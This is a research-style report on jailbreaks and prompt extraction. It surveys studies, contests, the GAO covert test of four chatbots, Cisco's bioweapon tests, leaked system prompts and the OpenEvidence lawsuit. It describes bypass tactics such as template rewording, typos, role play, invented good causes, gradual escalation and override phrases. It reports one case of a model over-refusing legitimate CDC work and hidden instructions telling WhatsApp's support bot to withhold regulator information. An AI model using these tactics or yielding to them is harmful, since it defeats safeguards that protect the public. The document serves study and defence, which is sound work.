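Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 larger groups on three versions of GPT-3.5. They combined each jailbreak with 390 questions and asked each question five times. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
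| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the set included questions about political lobbying and legal advice, which the model usually answered anyway. On questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak attached than the question alone. With some of the old templates attached, it refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the templates themselves. If so, the safeguard was easy to get around. Adding typos to a tenth of the words raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a template's original score.

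Some jailbreaks circulated for many months. People shared one that succeeded more than 95% of the time on early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. Public collections miss the jailbreaks that people keep private. Some Discord users asked others not to post theirs publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

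Some old templates still worked occasionally in 2025. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested whether templates could make AI agents leak data through their search tools. The 20 best succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs, and several of those had been public since at least 2023. These rates are far below those for GPT-3.5 in early 2023, but the task and models differed, so the comparison doesn't measure a decline.

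The evidence for the leading models of 2026 is less direct. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards are pushing attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. This suggests that copying an old template works less often than it did, but they didn't test that. They tested how well Anthropic's models perform once jailbroken. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could. This loss, known as the jailbreak tax, therefore offers little protection on the most capable models. A working jailbreak may be harder to find than in 2023, but it may also be more useful to an attacker.

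### Tactics in real conversations

Forum posts contain the jailbreaks people thought worth sharing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead draws on two large logs of chatbot conversations with users who had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent the users' messages to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those that produced a harmful reply. This step, meant to remove crude requests, left 16,854 messages.

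The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the whole set and add any new tactics it found. It extracted 105,438 examples, which fell into 5,688 clusters. The less familiar tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful part, presenting the request as humour, and assigning blame in case the model failed to comply.

The same method found 510 clusters in 666 templates from an earlier DAN collection. We would expect more variety from the conversation logs because they supplied 25 times as many messages. The average message used 6.3 tactics and the average template 6.6, so people chatting privately seem to combine tricks much as forum users do. The logs' total of 5,688 clusters also depends on GPT-4's labels and on how similar two tactics had to be to share a cluster. And because the filter kept only messages that worked on a weakly protected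 model, we can't tell from the logs how often people try to jailbreak a chatbot and fail.

Yu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreak templates from forums, websites and code repositories, leaving out any that forum users had voted down. Almost half (218) had the model simulate another AI, as many versions of DAN do, and 141 used other kinds of role play. 42 specified the form of the answer, 37 combined several methods, and only 10 relied on a plain excuse, such as a claim that the user was doing research.

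The researchers tried these templates on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Most attempts failed, even though the templates had passed the forum votes. The average success rate for each category was between 20% and 29%, and only four of the 448 templates worked more than half the time across all three models. Shen and colleagues' higher rates come from different questions and a different selection of prompts.

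### What beginners achieved

Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people to write jailbreaks. They classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking between 1 and 5 out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. All had used ChatGPT before. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, then asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

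Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and all of those requests failed. Many then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. But novices also came up with disguised requests and role play on their own, and their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who often reused wording from well-known jailbreaks. Some novices invented the claim that the story would protect somebody, for instance by teaching people to recognise false news. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed story.

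Experts did better overall, and some novices got only refusals. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. The study was probably too small to rule out a modest benefit.

These results show that a person with little experience could jailbreak GPT-3.5, but the task was fairly easy. In the researchers' own test of the 448 templates, requests for misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind. Anyone can also write a plausible fake news story, so the participants didn't need to check whether the answer was correct, as they would with a chemical recipe. The participants also rated their own expertise, and they may have misjudged it.

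### Contests

Contests attract many more people and record failed attempts as well as successful ones. HackAPrompt, which Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, drew more than 2,800 players from over 50 countries and offered $37,500 in prizes. Players chose among three models and faced ten challenges. In each challenge, a developer's prompt gave the model a task, such as translating a sentence, and the player had to make the model print a particular phrase or reveal a hidden key. The rules rewarded short prompts and doubled the score for beating ChatGPT.

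Players solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the remaining challenge, which accepted only emojis. Some solutions were very simple. In one challenge, several teams got the hidden key by typing only "key:", which the model then completed. Players wrote most of the prompts by hand, although some of the leading teams built software to share prompts and test them in bulk.

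Players could experiment in a practice area before submitting their best prompts for a score. About 560,000 practice attempts had a 7.7% success rate, compared with 83.2% for the roughly 42,000 submitted prompts. The difference gives some idea of how much a collection of published jailbreaks can overstate their authors' success rate.

Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defences written into the prompt don't work, and that having a second model check the output isn't foolproof either.

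Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built *Tensor Trust*, an online game in which players wrote both attacks and defences. Each player had a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The account's owner wrote instructions to go before and after a visitor's message, and the model had to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Attackers could see neither the instructions nor the code. If they got the model to print the words for granting access, they stole some of the owner's money. Owners couldn't simply tell the model to refuse everyone, because it had to admit anyone with the right code.

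The researchers published 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Attackers either extracted the code or got the model to ignore it. Players could read the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts, and copied the useful parts. In the first weeks, most attackers simply asked for access. Later they told the model to play a talking door with a new code, and after that many added a rare token that GPT-3.5 had trouble repeating. These techniques spread much as DAN had, but over nine weeks.

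Toyer and colleagues found that a user's message could override instructions labeled as system messages, and that long runs of repeated characters made the model ignore the text before them. Players could also cause errors by getting the model to write the marker that ends a message, which it should have treated as ordinary text. Better training wouldn't fix that problem, because the fault was partly in the software around the model.

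More recent contests have tested stronger defences and AI agents. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players. About 98% solved the first task, but only 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Players did better at manipulating the output (82.5%) than at extracting protected data (74.6%).

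The security company Gray Swan runs larger contests with support from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in March and April 2025 that offered $171,800 for making agents misbehave, either by chatting with them or by planting instructions in material they would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a contest limited to planted instructions. Its 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 (about 13%) succeeded. HackAPrompt's success rate was 83%, but its rules and targets were very different. Gray Swan held six rounds of such a contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

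Contest players differ from typical criminals in that they see their results immediately, compete for points and don't risk losing an account. In HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, they also only had to get the model to output a harmless phrase or a code. Safety training doesn't particularly teach models to refuse such requests, so these two contests are better evidence about prompt injection and extraction than about harmful answers.

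### How attackers describe the work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 attackers about themselves in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included software engineers, professors, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Some attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time.

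Most interviewees jailbroke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun. Some wanted to expose risks, including one who hoped to show that OpenAI didn't have its models under control. Others mentioned getting hired or attracting attention online. All said they meant no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to admit to a crime in an interview. The sample also probably missed people who kept their jailbreaks secret, because the researchers looked for people who shared theirs openly.

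The researchers listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. Laboratories later tested several of these, such as Base64, gradual escalation, and flattering or forceful styles of address. One interviewee had got ChatGPT to explain how to raise the dead by asking for a poem. Others regenerated a reply until they got a better one, or started a new chat because the old one had gone wrong.

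Few interviewees described jailbreaking as engineering. One compared it to "hacking at something with a machete", and another rejected the word "toolbox" and preferred "pile of powders and potions", with unknown contents. The researchers call this an alchemist's mindset. Skill was largely intuition about what a model would do, which people developed by trying things and reading each other's screenshots. Most kept no organised record of their prompts, though many thought they should.

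Apart from the professionals, most interviewees estimated that an attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, though they might spend a day on one they planned to write about. Jailbreaks often stopped working within weeks, so interviewees had to keep finding new wording. One interviewee predicted that attacks that exploit real ambiguity about what a model should answer would outlast those that tell it to ignore its instructions.

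Inie and colleagues argue that jailbreaking chatbots with words is the first kind of computer hacking to require no particular computing knowledge. That is true of the basic activity, but many of their interviewees knew a great deal about computers. Some used programming languages in their prompts, or ran a model with their own system prompt to check what an attack revealed. Such knowledge may well help even when the attack contains only ordinary sentences.

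### Words compared with computed strings

Computed strings take very different resources to produce:

| | Writing a jailbreak | Computing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A browser and perhaps a copied template | A search program and usually a copy of a model's weights |
| Effort | Often 15 minutes to an afternoon of trial and error | Many automated trials on a computer |
| Knowledge | Fluent writing and a feel for how models respond | Programming and some machine learning |
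| Result | Text that a person can read and revise | Often scrambled text |

Once somebody has published a computed string, anyone can paste it into a chatbot. But if a vendor blocks the string, a user who doesn't understand why it worked can't easily repair it, whereas DAN's users could rewrite a paragraph when their prompt was blocked.

Readable attacks are also harder to filter. *WildTeaming at Scale* used a language model to combine tactics from real conversations into new jailbreaks, then compared these with computed strings. One measure was perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, the readable jailbreaks averaged 8.65 and the computed strings 4,063, so a simple filter could pick out the strings.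 The readable jailbreaks also succeeded slightly more often, on 93.1% of requests compared with 89.9%.

Software can now do much of the writing, as Hagendorff and colleagues showed with reasoning models. When Yu and colleagues had a language model keep rewriting 766 failed prompts from their user study, 729 of them eventually worked. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies from the WildTeaming researchers' published dataset to 125 harmful requests. They then used the better results to train models that turn a plain request into a jailbreak without a template or human revision.

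## Outside tests of chatbots on sale

In many laboratory experiments, researchers send requests straight to a model, but customers use a finished product, whose vendor may also filter messages, delete answers and close accounts. To find out whether jailbreaks get past these safeguards, testers must open an account and ask for something harmful. Three organisations or partnerships published such tests in 2026, and the most thorough came from the US government.

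### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, got four commercial chatbots to plan terrorist attacks, without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to describe how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), which is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

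GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it settled on two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and gave each platform a letter from A to D. GAO published the results by letter only, so readers can't tell which results belong to which company's product.

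Each of the four platforms was tested once, and all produced information that GAO considered usable in an attack. All four suggested a method and a specific place, and three suggested when to attack. Each test took less than 12 hours, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

In every test, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards, which refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO got around them with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and it has not published the prompts. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which draws on reporting by MS NOW, one platform locked the investigators' account only after it had given them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. Locking an account after it has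 received an answer may still stop the user from getting more.

One company reviewed its records with GAO and found that the investigators had sent more than 300 prompts. About a third of the prompts got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful, according to Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026).

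The platform refused about two-thirds of the prompts but still failed its only test. Those thirds leave almost no room for a harmful answer, yet GAO obtained a plan. The fractions may be rough, or much of the plan may have come from answers that looked harmless individually, which a filter that checks each reply separately could miss.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO checked whether the instructions would work, which most laboratory studies do not do. It asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included a bomb squad commander from a large metropolitan area's fire department. Walsh told FedScoop that experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the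 grid would have an effect.

The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another did not account for high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack. That seems fair for errors an attacker would notice on arrival, but having experts read a plan can't fully replace a trial, which GAO could not run.

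GAO concluded that its investigators could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. The test can't support a claim that strong, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid mistakes in building or using them, and escape notice for long enough to act. In one case mentioned by ABC News, an AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed. But missiles are much harder to make than the weapons in GAO's scenarios, and ABC News also reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

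### The companies' replies

GAO printed letters from all four companies. No company denied that people can get dangerous information out of chatbots, but they disputed parts of the test and what it meant.

All four said they had improved their products since the spring. Mascaro quotes Google's point that GAO had tested earlier models. This is a limitation, because vendors had released new models by the time of publication, about six months after the test. The test still shows what a customer could get in the spring. A company's own assurance is weak evidence that the same techniques would now fail, and only a repeat of the test could show whether they do.

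SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that GAO had used a paid account in the United States. The company considers such accounts a lower risk and moderates them differently, according to Raw Story. The results may therefore not apply to free accounts or other countries. Anyone with a payment card can buy a subscription, which slightly weakens the company's defence, although a paying customer is presumably easier to trace.

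Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. GAO did not disclose its techniques, but this wording suggests that they included false explanations, much like the good causes that novices invented in Yu and colleagues' user study. Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings, and that it uses several safeguards because it assumes that "any single protection can be defeated". GAO's test is a fair challenge to that approach, because the investigators faced whatever safeguards each product had at the time.

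FedScoop also reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and there is a good case for its objection. Random assignment kept GAO from giving a platform the scenario it expected that platform to fail. But each platform got only one try at one scenario, which isn't enough to rank them. A platform that gave a worse plan might have had a harder task or an investigator who was less effective that day.

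### The missing search-engine comparison

The most important objection was that GAO had no control group. According to Raw Story, the companies argued that without one, nobody could tell whether the investigators would have found the same material with a search engine.

GAO concedes on the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence* that the information is not new. In GAO's view, the platforms helped by combining it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, since someone using a search engine still has to find the right pages, understand them and fit them together. But GAO didn't have a second team do the job without a chatbot, so "weeks or months" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

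In a proper comparison, GAO might recruit 40 people without relevant training and give each the same goal and 12 hours. Half, chosen at random, would use a chatbot and the techniques for getting past its safeguards. The other half would use only a search engine with its AI features switched off. Experts would then mark all the plans without knowing which tools each person had used.

If 15 of the 20 chatbot users produce a workable plan and only 5 of the 20 search users do, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, and the jailbreak has made an attack considerably easier to plan. If 15 people succeed in each group, the chatbot has not changed the success rate, though it may have saved them time. The comparison has to cover whole plans because GAO thinks putting the facts together is the part that takes weeks. Showing that every fact in a chatbot's answer also appears somewhere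 online would therefore not be enough.

Such a trial would also separate the investigators' ability from the chatbot's. GAO's staff are professional investigators and had access to experts. They may have recognised a bad answer and asked again where a beginner would have believed it. Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The test shows that GAO's investigators could do this, but a less capable person might need much longer or give up.

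A search-engine control helps show how much danger a jailbreak adds, but not whether the safeguards failed. If a vendor trains its chatbot never to give football scores and a user talks it into giving one, the rule has failed, even though newspapers print the score. GAO's test provides evidence of such failures because the platforms refused requests at first, then supplied what they had refused after the investigators changed their approach. In one bomb test, for example, the platform first refused to give details of how to build the device, then gave them.

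GAO therefore showed that in spring 2026 a person using known techniques could get past the safeguards of each of the four most popular chatbots and obtain a plan that experts took seriously. One success per chatbot was enough to show this.

The test is too small to show how often such attempts succeed. If the true chance of success on each platform were only 50%, GAO would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding on all four, so its result is compatible with a fair number of failures in other attempts. One success on a single platform is very little evidence of the success rate there.

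### Cisco's questions about biological weapons

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on tests by Cisco, which makes networking equipment and sells security products. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays the main result, that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. They gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions, an approach similar to the Crescendo method from the experiments on long conversations.

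The five turns can't be compared directly with the 300 or more prompts that GAO sent to one platform, because the targets differed. GAO wanted a complete plan, while "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a disease to a laboratory procedure. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, attributes the chatbots' failures to persistent conversation. To judge how easy it was, we would need to know how many conversations didn't produce such information, as well as how many turns the successful ones took.

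Constantin's article mentions biology experts who judged some responses "dangerously accurate". They seem to have been judging ChatGPT's answers to ordinary users, hundreds of whom asked about poisons after a model upgrade in summer 2025. If so, it is worrying that ordinary users received such answers, but the phrase isn't evidence about the quality of the answers Cisco obtained.

The article's headline also gives an attack success rate of 88%. This matches the top of the range in a broader Cisco study from May, *Proprietary Problems* by Conley and Chang (2026), so it probably doesn't come from the questions about biological weapons. They tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single messages each, and with 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. They scored each single message as a pass or a fail, and each attack in a conversation by whether it succeeded.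 The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the models and for the whole group.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Range for all 15 | 2.19–64.91 | 7.89–88.30 |

Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nine times as often in longer conversations as in single messages, so a vendor that tested it only with single messages would have underestimated its weakness. But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in longer conversations, where the success rate against Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations by about 45 points. Somebody using a product built on the model might never know about this difference.

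The conversation figures count individual attacks, and conversations contained nearly five attacks on average. The share of conversations in which the attacker got at least one forbidden answer could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

None of these rates can be used to estimate how often the models would help with biological weapons. The May study covered many kinds of content, and in the single-message tests the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that fails on those may still refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen. Conley and Chang also note that they tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Vendors have built special classifiers for biology, among other subjects, so the difference between model and product may be especially large there. The July result suggests that these extra safeguards sometimes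 fail, but doesn't show how often.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI Defense, a product for securing companies' chatbots and AI agents, and customers have more reason to buy it if they think the models are unsafe. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the May study includes a clear account of its limits. But it may explain why the subtitle has leading models "collapse" in long conversations, when fewer than 8% of attacks succeeded against the least vulnerable model.

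Stricter safeguards could also block legitimate requests. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. This was presumably over-refusal. A test made up only of requests for dangerous information would have counted those refusals as successes.

### When a plain request is enough

GAO and Cisco both set out to get past safeguards. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test based on 720 responses from ten chatbots. Plain requests were often enough to get harmful answers.

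OpenAI criticised the study. Any count of harmful answers can be disputed, because researchers have to decide which answers are harmful. The address of a public building is not secret, but if a chatbot gives it to a user who has just hinted at violence, one person may count that as help with an attack and another as an ordinary answer. GAO's experts had to answer the narrower question of whether a plan would work.

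| | GAO | Cisco, July 2026 | Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Ten |
| Scale | One test per platform, with over 300 prompts on one of them | Conversations of up to five turns | 720 responses |
| Wording | Common bypass techniques | Gradual steering around restrictions | Often a plain request |
| Goal | A workable attack plan | Information about biological weapons | Harmful answers |
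| Who ran it | Auditors for Congress | A company that sells AI security | A campaign group and a news organisation |
| Best evidence for | Safeguards that engaged and then failed | Safeguards that failed in a short conversation | Safeguards that were weak or missing |

If the researchers divided the responses equally, each chatbot supplied 72, enough to estimate its rate of harmful answers to within about 12 percentage points either way. GAO's single test per platform can't give such an estimate. But GAO's long conversations are closer to how someone would behave if they were determined to get an answer despite a refusal.

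The March study also shows why a harmful answer doesn't by itself prove a jailbreak. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question the first time somebody asks it plainly, the vendor may never have trained the model to refuse that kind of question, or may have decided to allow it. There may also be a rule against answering, but the model may follow it too unreliably to refuse every plain request.

Whether a safeguard failed or was missing makes no difference to somebody harmed by the answer, though a missing one is arguably worse because anyone can exploit it without skill or persistence. The distinction matters to the vendor because the repairs differ. To add a missing safeguard, the vendor has to decide on a rule and train the model or a filter to apply it. When a safeguard has failed, the rule already exists, and the vendor has to make it hold for wordings that nobody has tried yet.

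Testers can check whether rewording a request defeated a safeguard by first sending the plain request several times, since a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. If a chatbot refuses 19 of 20 plain requests but answers 12 of 20 reworded ones, the rewording has defeated a safeguard that mostly worked. If it answers 12 of 20 either way, the rewording made no difference, and a headline about a jailbreak would be misleading.

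## Cases of leaked system prompts, and whether leaks matter

A leaked system prompt is much less dangerous than a workable plan for a bomb. It typically contains a few pages of instructions about tone, tools and subjects to avoid, and a leak may embarrass the company more than it harms it. Companies still try to keep their prompts private, and one has sued competitors for trying to extract them from its chatbot. Whether the prompts are worth keeping secret depends partly on what they contain.

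### Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and asked what came before them. It printed a list of rules. According to these rules, it was the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search, had to identify itself as "Bing Search", and could not disclose its internal alias, Sydney.

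Another user, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the rules again on 9 February. Microsoft at first told journalists only that Sydney was the code name of an earlier version, which it was phasing out. Vendors rarely confirm leaks plainly, but on 14 February Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Liu's method worked and that the rules were genuine.

Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns and added more rules, including one to end the conversation if the chatbot disagreed with the user. By then the chatbot's hostile replies were in the news, so Microsoft probably made these changes because of the replies and not the leak.

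In May 2023 von Hagen extracted the system prompt of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt* (Willison, 2023) describes how he posed as an OpenAI developer who needed to see the assistant's rules to configure it. One rule prohibited the assistant from revealing the rules. GitHub doesn't appear to have confirmed the text, so the only evidence for it is von Hagen's extraction. Willison recommended that developers stop trying to prevent such leaks, because a ban on leaking only makes the eventual leak more embarrassing.

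### Long prompts and unused ones

In May 2025, a much longer text, roughly 24,000 tokens, appeared on GitHub, described as the system prompt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of it was technical instructions on when to search the web, how to cite the results, and how to use other tools.

Anthropic had already published the general part of Claude's prompts, so anyone could compare that part with the leak. The published version left out the tool instructions, which made up most of the length, so extraction was the only source for those. The text that someone posted in July 2026 as the prompt of Claude Opus 5 should be checked the same way. Any passage that Anthropic has published is confirmed, and the rest is only as reliable as the extraction.

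Even when a vendor confirms that a leaked prompt is genuine, the prompt may not be in use. Willison's collection *57 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (2025) includes one from Windsurf, a program for writing code. The prompt described the model as an expert coder who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor had been killed for careless work, and who would earn a billion dollars for doing well. Willison found it by searching the installed program's files, not by questioning a chatbot. A Windsurf engineer then confirmed the text was real but said that it was for research and that no live product used it.

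### WhatsApp's hidden notes

The WhatsApp leak of October 2026 didn't involve jailbreaking either. Dan Saltman runs Redact, which sells software for deleting old social media posts. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), he reports that on 8 October Redact noticed hidden text in the source of a WhatsApp help page. The company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 such notes on 80 of them.

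Most of the notes were harmless. Some, for example, explained that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store (Cornelißen, 2026, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*). But two restricted what a chatbot could tell people about their rights.

One note was about people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp lets users delete an account only from inside the app, so these people have to wait for automatic deletion, which can take up to a year in the United States. The note's instructions to the chatbot were to explain the waiting periods and not to recommend contacting data protection authorities or other regulators.

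The other note applied whenever a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It told the chatbot not to discuss WhatsApp's liability or quote its terms, and not to mention privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up.

WhatsApp confirmed to WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and said a bug had made them appear in the help pages. It said it wanted its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That reasonably explains much of the second note, since few companies would want a chatbot to argue about liability, and the note did send users to a qualified lawyer. It doesn't explain the first note well, because telling users that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells them they can complain to one.

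The notes disappeared between 15 and 18 October. Redact benefits when people worry about their data, but readers can check its claims against the Internet Archive, whose copy of the account deletion page from 9 October contains the note and whose copy from 18 October doesn't. The copies can't show what the chatbot told people, because models don't always follow their instructions. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, also asks how long the notes had been there.

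Of these cases, this one best supports the view that the public should be able to see system prompts. A user who asked the chatbot for help and got a polite, accurate answer about waiting periods could not have known that the answer left out the regulator.

### What attackers and rivals can gain

Vendors argue that a leaked prompt helps attackers, and sometimes it does. In December 2024 Willison described security specialist Johann Rehberger's research on xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. An attacker who knew this could plant instructions that took effect only for one named person or for users in the United States. Rehberger reported several problems of this kind to xAI, which classed them all as "Informational" and closed the reports.

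Rehberger also obtained the prompt of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. The prompt required the agent to ask for confirmation before buying something or sending a message, but not before adding an item to a cart. That information would be useful to somebody designing a malicious web page. Still, a confirmation step can protect customers even if the attacker knows about it, unlike a precaution that depends on secrecy, which fails once one person extracts the prompt.

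Customers can also use the information in leaked prompts. Willison found the Operator prompt better written than any of OpenAI's official documentation. In it, OpenAI told the agent to refuse tasks related to song lyrics, listed alongside alcohol, weapons and gambling. Without the leak, a customer whose harmless request about a song failed would have had to guess why.

Another concern is that rivals could copy a prompt. If Acme spends months testing instructions for its shop assistant, another shop could extract them in an afternoon and use them with the same model. If Acme rents that model from a vendor, the prompt may be most of what it has built. A company that trains its own model has less to lose, because a copied prompt doesn't include the model. One company has gone to court over this concern.

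### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers medical questions for doctors. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses them of trying dozens of times to extract the chatbot's system prompt. Mullie allegedly registered with the credentials of a medical professional in Florida. Some of the messages asked for the prompt along with a question about a drug's side effects, and others disguised the request as a question about what to prescribe.

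Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. This definition doesn't exclude system prompts. OpenEvidence argued that a company gets much of its competitive edge from its prompt, which it writes after studying the market, its users and its competitors. It accepted that companies test each other's chatbots, which it compared to tasting a rival's soda, but it likened extracting the prompt to sneaking into the factory for the recipe.

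The complaint also makes the system prompt sound more technical than it is. It describes the prompt as representing the model's underlying algorithms and as a method of fine-tuning, which normally means further training. A system prompt is text in the model's context and doesn't change the model's weights. This mistake doesn't defeat the claim, since text such as a soda recipe can be a trade secret.

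Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's case. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had never identified what was secret about its prompt, even in a sealed filing, and had relied on metaphors such as "brain" and "crown jewel". It also argued that the law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, while OpenEvidence alleged only attempts. According to Pathway, the case was based on a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope.

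Those are strong objections. Pathway Medical also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. This argument is weaker, because one company can keep its prompts secret even if another publishes its own. The two sides also disagreed about the registration. Pathway said that Mullie, a licensed doctor in Canada, had no US provider number and had signed up under his own name. It added that an OpenEvidence engineer with no medical licence had joined Pathway's service by posing as a doctor.

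The dispute shows how awkward a trade secret claim over a system prompt can be. A vendor whose chatbot refuses to reveal its prompt has lost nothing and may have no case. If the chatbot does reveal it, the defendant can argue that the prompt isn't secret because the chatbot will give it to anyone who asks. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) raised this second problem in an article on a related suit. *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that lawyers and professors were already discussing the claim in March 2025.

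Much may depend on how the person got access. The statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, but not reverse engineering, which includes buying a product and taking it apart. Questioning a public chatbot anonymously seems closer to reverse engineering. Someone who logs in with another person's credentials is in a much worse legal position, whatever they then type.

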